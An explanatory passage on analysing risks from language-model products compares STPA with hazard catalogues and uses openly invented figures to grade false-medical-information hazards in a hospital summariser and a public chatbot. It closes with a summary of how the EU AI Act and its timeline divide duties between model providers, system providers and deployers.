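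In the hospital, the analysis might start with a patient receiving a drug they are allergic to. One control is that the doctor checks the summary against the notes. The doctor might skip this check, open the wrong patient's notes, do it after prescribing, or stop halfway through a long file. Or a nurse might record a new allergy an hour after the model wrote a correct summary. The patient is then in danger even though the model made no mistake, so someone working from a list of model errors could easily overlook the case.

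### Which approach finds more?

No experiment described here compares STPA with a hazard catalogue for a language model. The closest evidence comes from older software. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly assigned 21 students to three groups and had them analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system.

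The students used STPA and two traditional methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst asks how each part could fail. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but needed more time. They found the three methods about equally easy to use.

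This evidence only modestly supports starting from losses. Fault tree analysis also starts from an unwanted outcome, so STPA's advantage must have come at least partly from something else, perhaps its coverage of controls that work as designed but at the wrong moment. The students were also beginners, and a longer list of requirements is not necessarily better.

The finding about time conflicts with a claim by Leveson and John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), they consider STPA faster and more thorough than traditional methods. Experienced analysts may well be faster than students, but Leveson and Thomas also have a stake in the method.

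STPA can miss hazards too. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares it with an extended version that also covers how developers build and train the learned components. The standard version found only some of the hazards, while the extended one found more but was slower and more complicated. The same people designed the extended version and made the comparison.

A hospital could reasonably use both approaches. A catalogue takes little effort to read and includes mechanisms that hospital staff may never have heard of, such as hidden instructions in a document. STPA is more likely to reveal that nobody checks the summaries on a night shift.

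### One hazard in two products

False medical information is a hazard for both the public chatbot and the hospital's summariser. The table compares the two products before any grading.

| | Public chatbot | Hospital-notes summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Anyone with a health question, and people they advise | Patients, through the staff who treat them |
| Where the falsehood enters | The model's weights, a web page or the user's question | The model's summary or the notes themselves |
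| Worst likely result | Someone delays emergency care or stops a vital drug | A patient receives a drug they are allergic to |
| Existing checks | Warnings, links and the user's own judgement | A doctor compares the summary with the notes; a pharmacist asks the patient about allergies and medicines |

The worst result is severe in both cases, so the grade depends on likelihood. The following numbers are invented to show the method.

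Suppose the hospital produces 50,000 summaries a year. The model introduces a dangerous error into 20 of every 1,000, and doctors catch 18 of them. Another 10 repeat a false entry from the notes. Doctors catch none of these, because the summary and the notes agree, but the pharmacist catches five. That leaves seven dangerous summaries in every 1,000, or 350 a year. If one in 100 leads to severe harm, the hospital can expect 3.5 such cases a year.

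Suppose the chatbot answers ten million health questions a year and 3% of the answers contain a dangerous falsehood. If users act on 5% of those 300,000 answers, and one in 1,000 of these decisions leads to severe harm, the result is 15 cases of severe harm a year.

A severity-and-likelihood matrix turns such estimates into grades. Organisations draw their own, and this one is only an example.

| Severity | Less than one case a year | One to ten cases a year | More than ten cases a year |
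|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: no treatment needed | Low | Low | Medium |
| Moderate: treatment needed | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe: lasting injury or death | Medium | High (summariser) | Very high (chatbot) |

The chatbot gets the worse grade, but severe harm follows only 1.5 in a million of its answers, compared with 70 in a million summaries. A matrix based on harm per use could therefore reverse the order. A regulator might care most about the total, while a patient would care about the risk from one summary. The grade also depends on where the system's boundaries are drawn. A supplier that serves 20 such hospitals would expect 70 cases a year and would have to grade the same summariser "very high".

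A grade can also stay the same when the risk changes a lot. If tired doctors caught only half of the model's errors instead of 90%, the expected number of severe cases would rise from 3.5 to 7.5 a year, but the grade would still be "high". If prescription software acted on the summaries before doctors read them, the number would rise to 12.5 and the grade to "very high", even if the pharmacist still caught five of the ten repeated errors.

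The products don't cause all of this harm. The false entries were already in the notes, and a doctor without a summariser might have believed them too. Errors the model introduces account for only about one of the 3.5 cases. The fair comparison for the chatbot is with what people would otherwise have done, such as searching the web.

A hospital cannot fill in these numbers alone. It needs the developer, or the supplier acting for the developer, to report how often the model adds or omits something important when summarising similar notes, using the version and instructions the hospital will use. The hospital also needs to know whether the model points out contradictions in the notes or silently picks one account, and how much notice the hospital will get before an update. The chatbot's operator needs different facts, including how often the model declines to answer, how it treats unreliable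 web pages, and whether it asks about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned.

Published documentation may not contain the answers. Developers often describe a model in a short document called a model card. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues extracted only about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk from nearly 460,000 cards on Hugging Face.

### How EU law divides the work

The EU's AI Act also separates models from systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models, including large language models, according to their capabilities. In the hospital example, the AI company is the provider of the model, the supplier is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer. The company behind a public chatbot is often the provider of both the model and the system.

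The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits, with some exemptions for open models. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties. For models with systemic risk, it names four risks to assess in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

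A large disinformation campaign could therefore fall under manipulation, but an invented side effect or a repeated allergy normally would not, because nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. Providers also have to look for other systemic risks. They could count widespread medical errors among these, but only if they expected significant effects across the EU. Ordinary mistakes are mostly left to the rules for systems.

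Those rules are strictest for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, ensure that the system is suitably accurate and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. That requirement does not clearly cover a false allergy listed in an otherwise typical patient record.

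Whether the hospital's summariser is high-risk depends largely on whether its intended purpose makes it a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk, but its provider must make sure users know they are talking to an AI.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them but left the existing duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

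| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First prohibitions; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on generating non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

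Technical standards are late as well. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. European Parliament Research notes that following the Code of Practice does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

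In December 2026, a supplier can expect general documentation from the model's developer, but the AI Act does not require the developer to measure how often its model adds a diagnosis when summarising hospital notes. A hospital that wants that figure should ask for it in the contract, or check a sample of summaries against the notes before any reach a ward.
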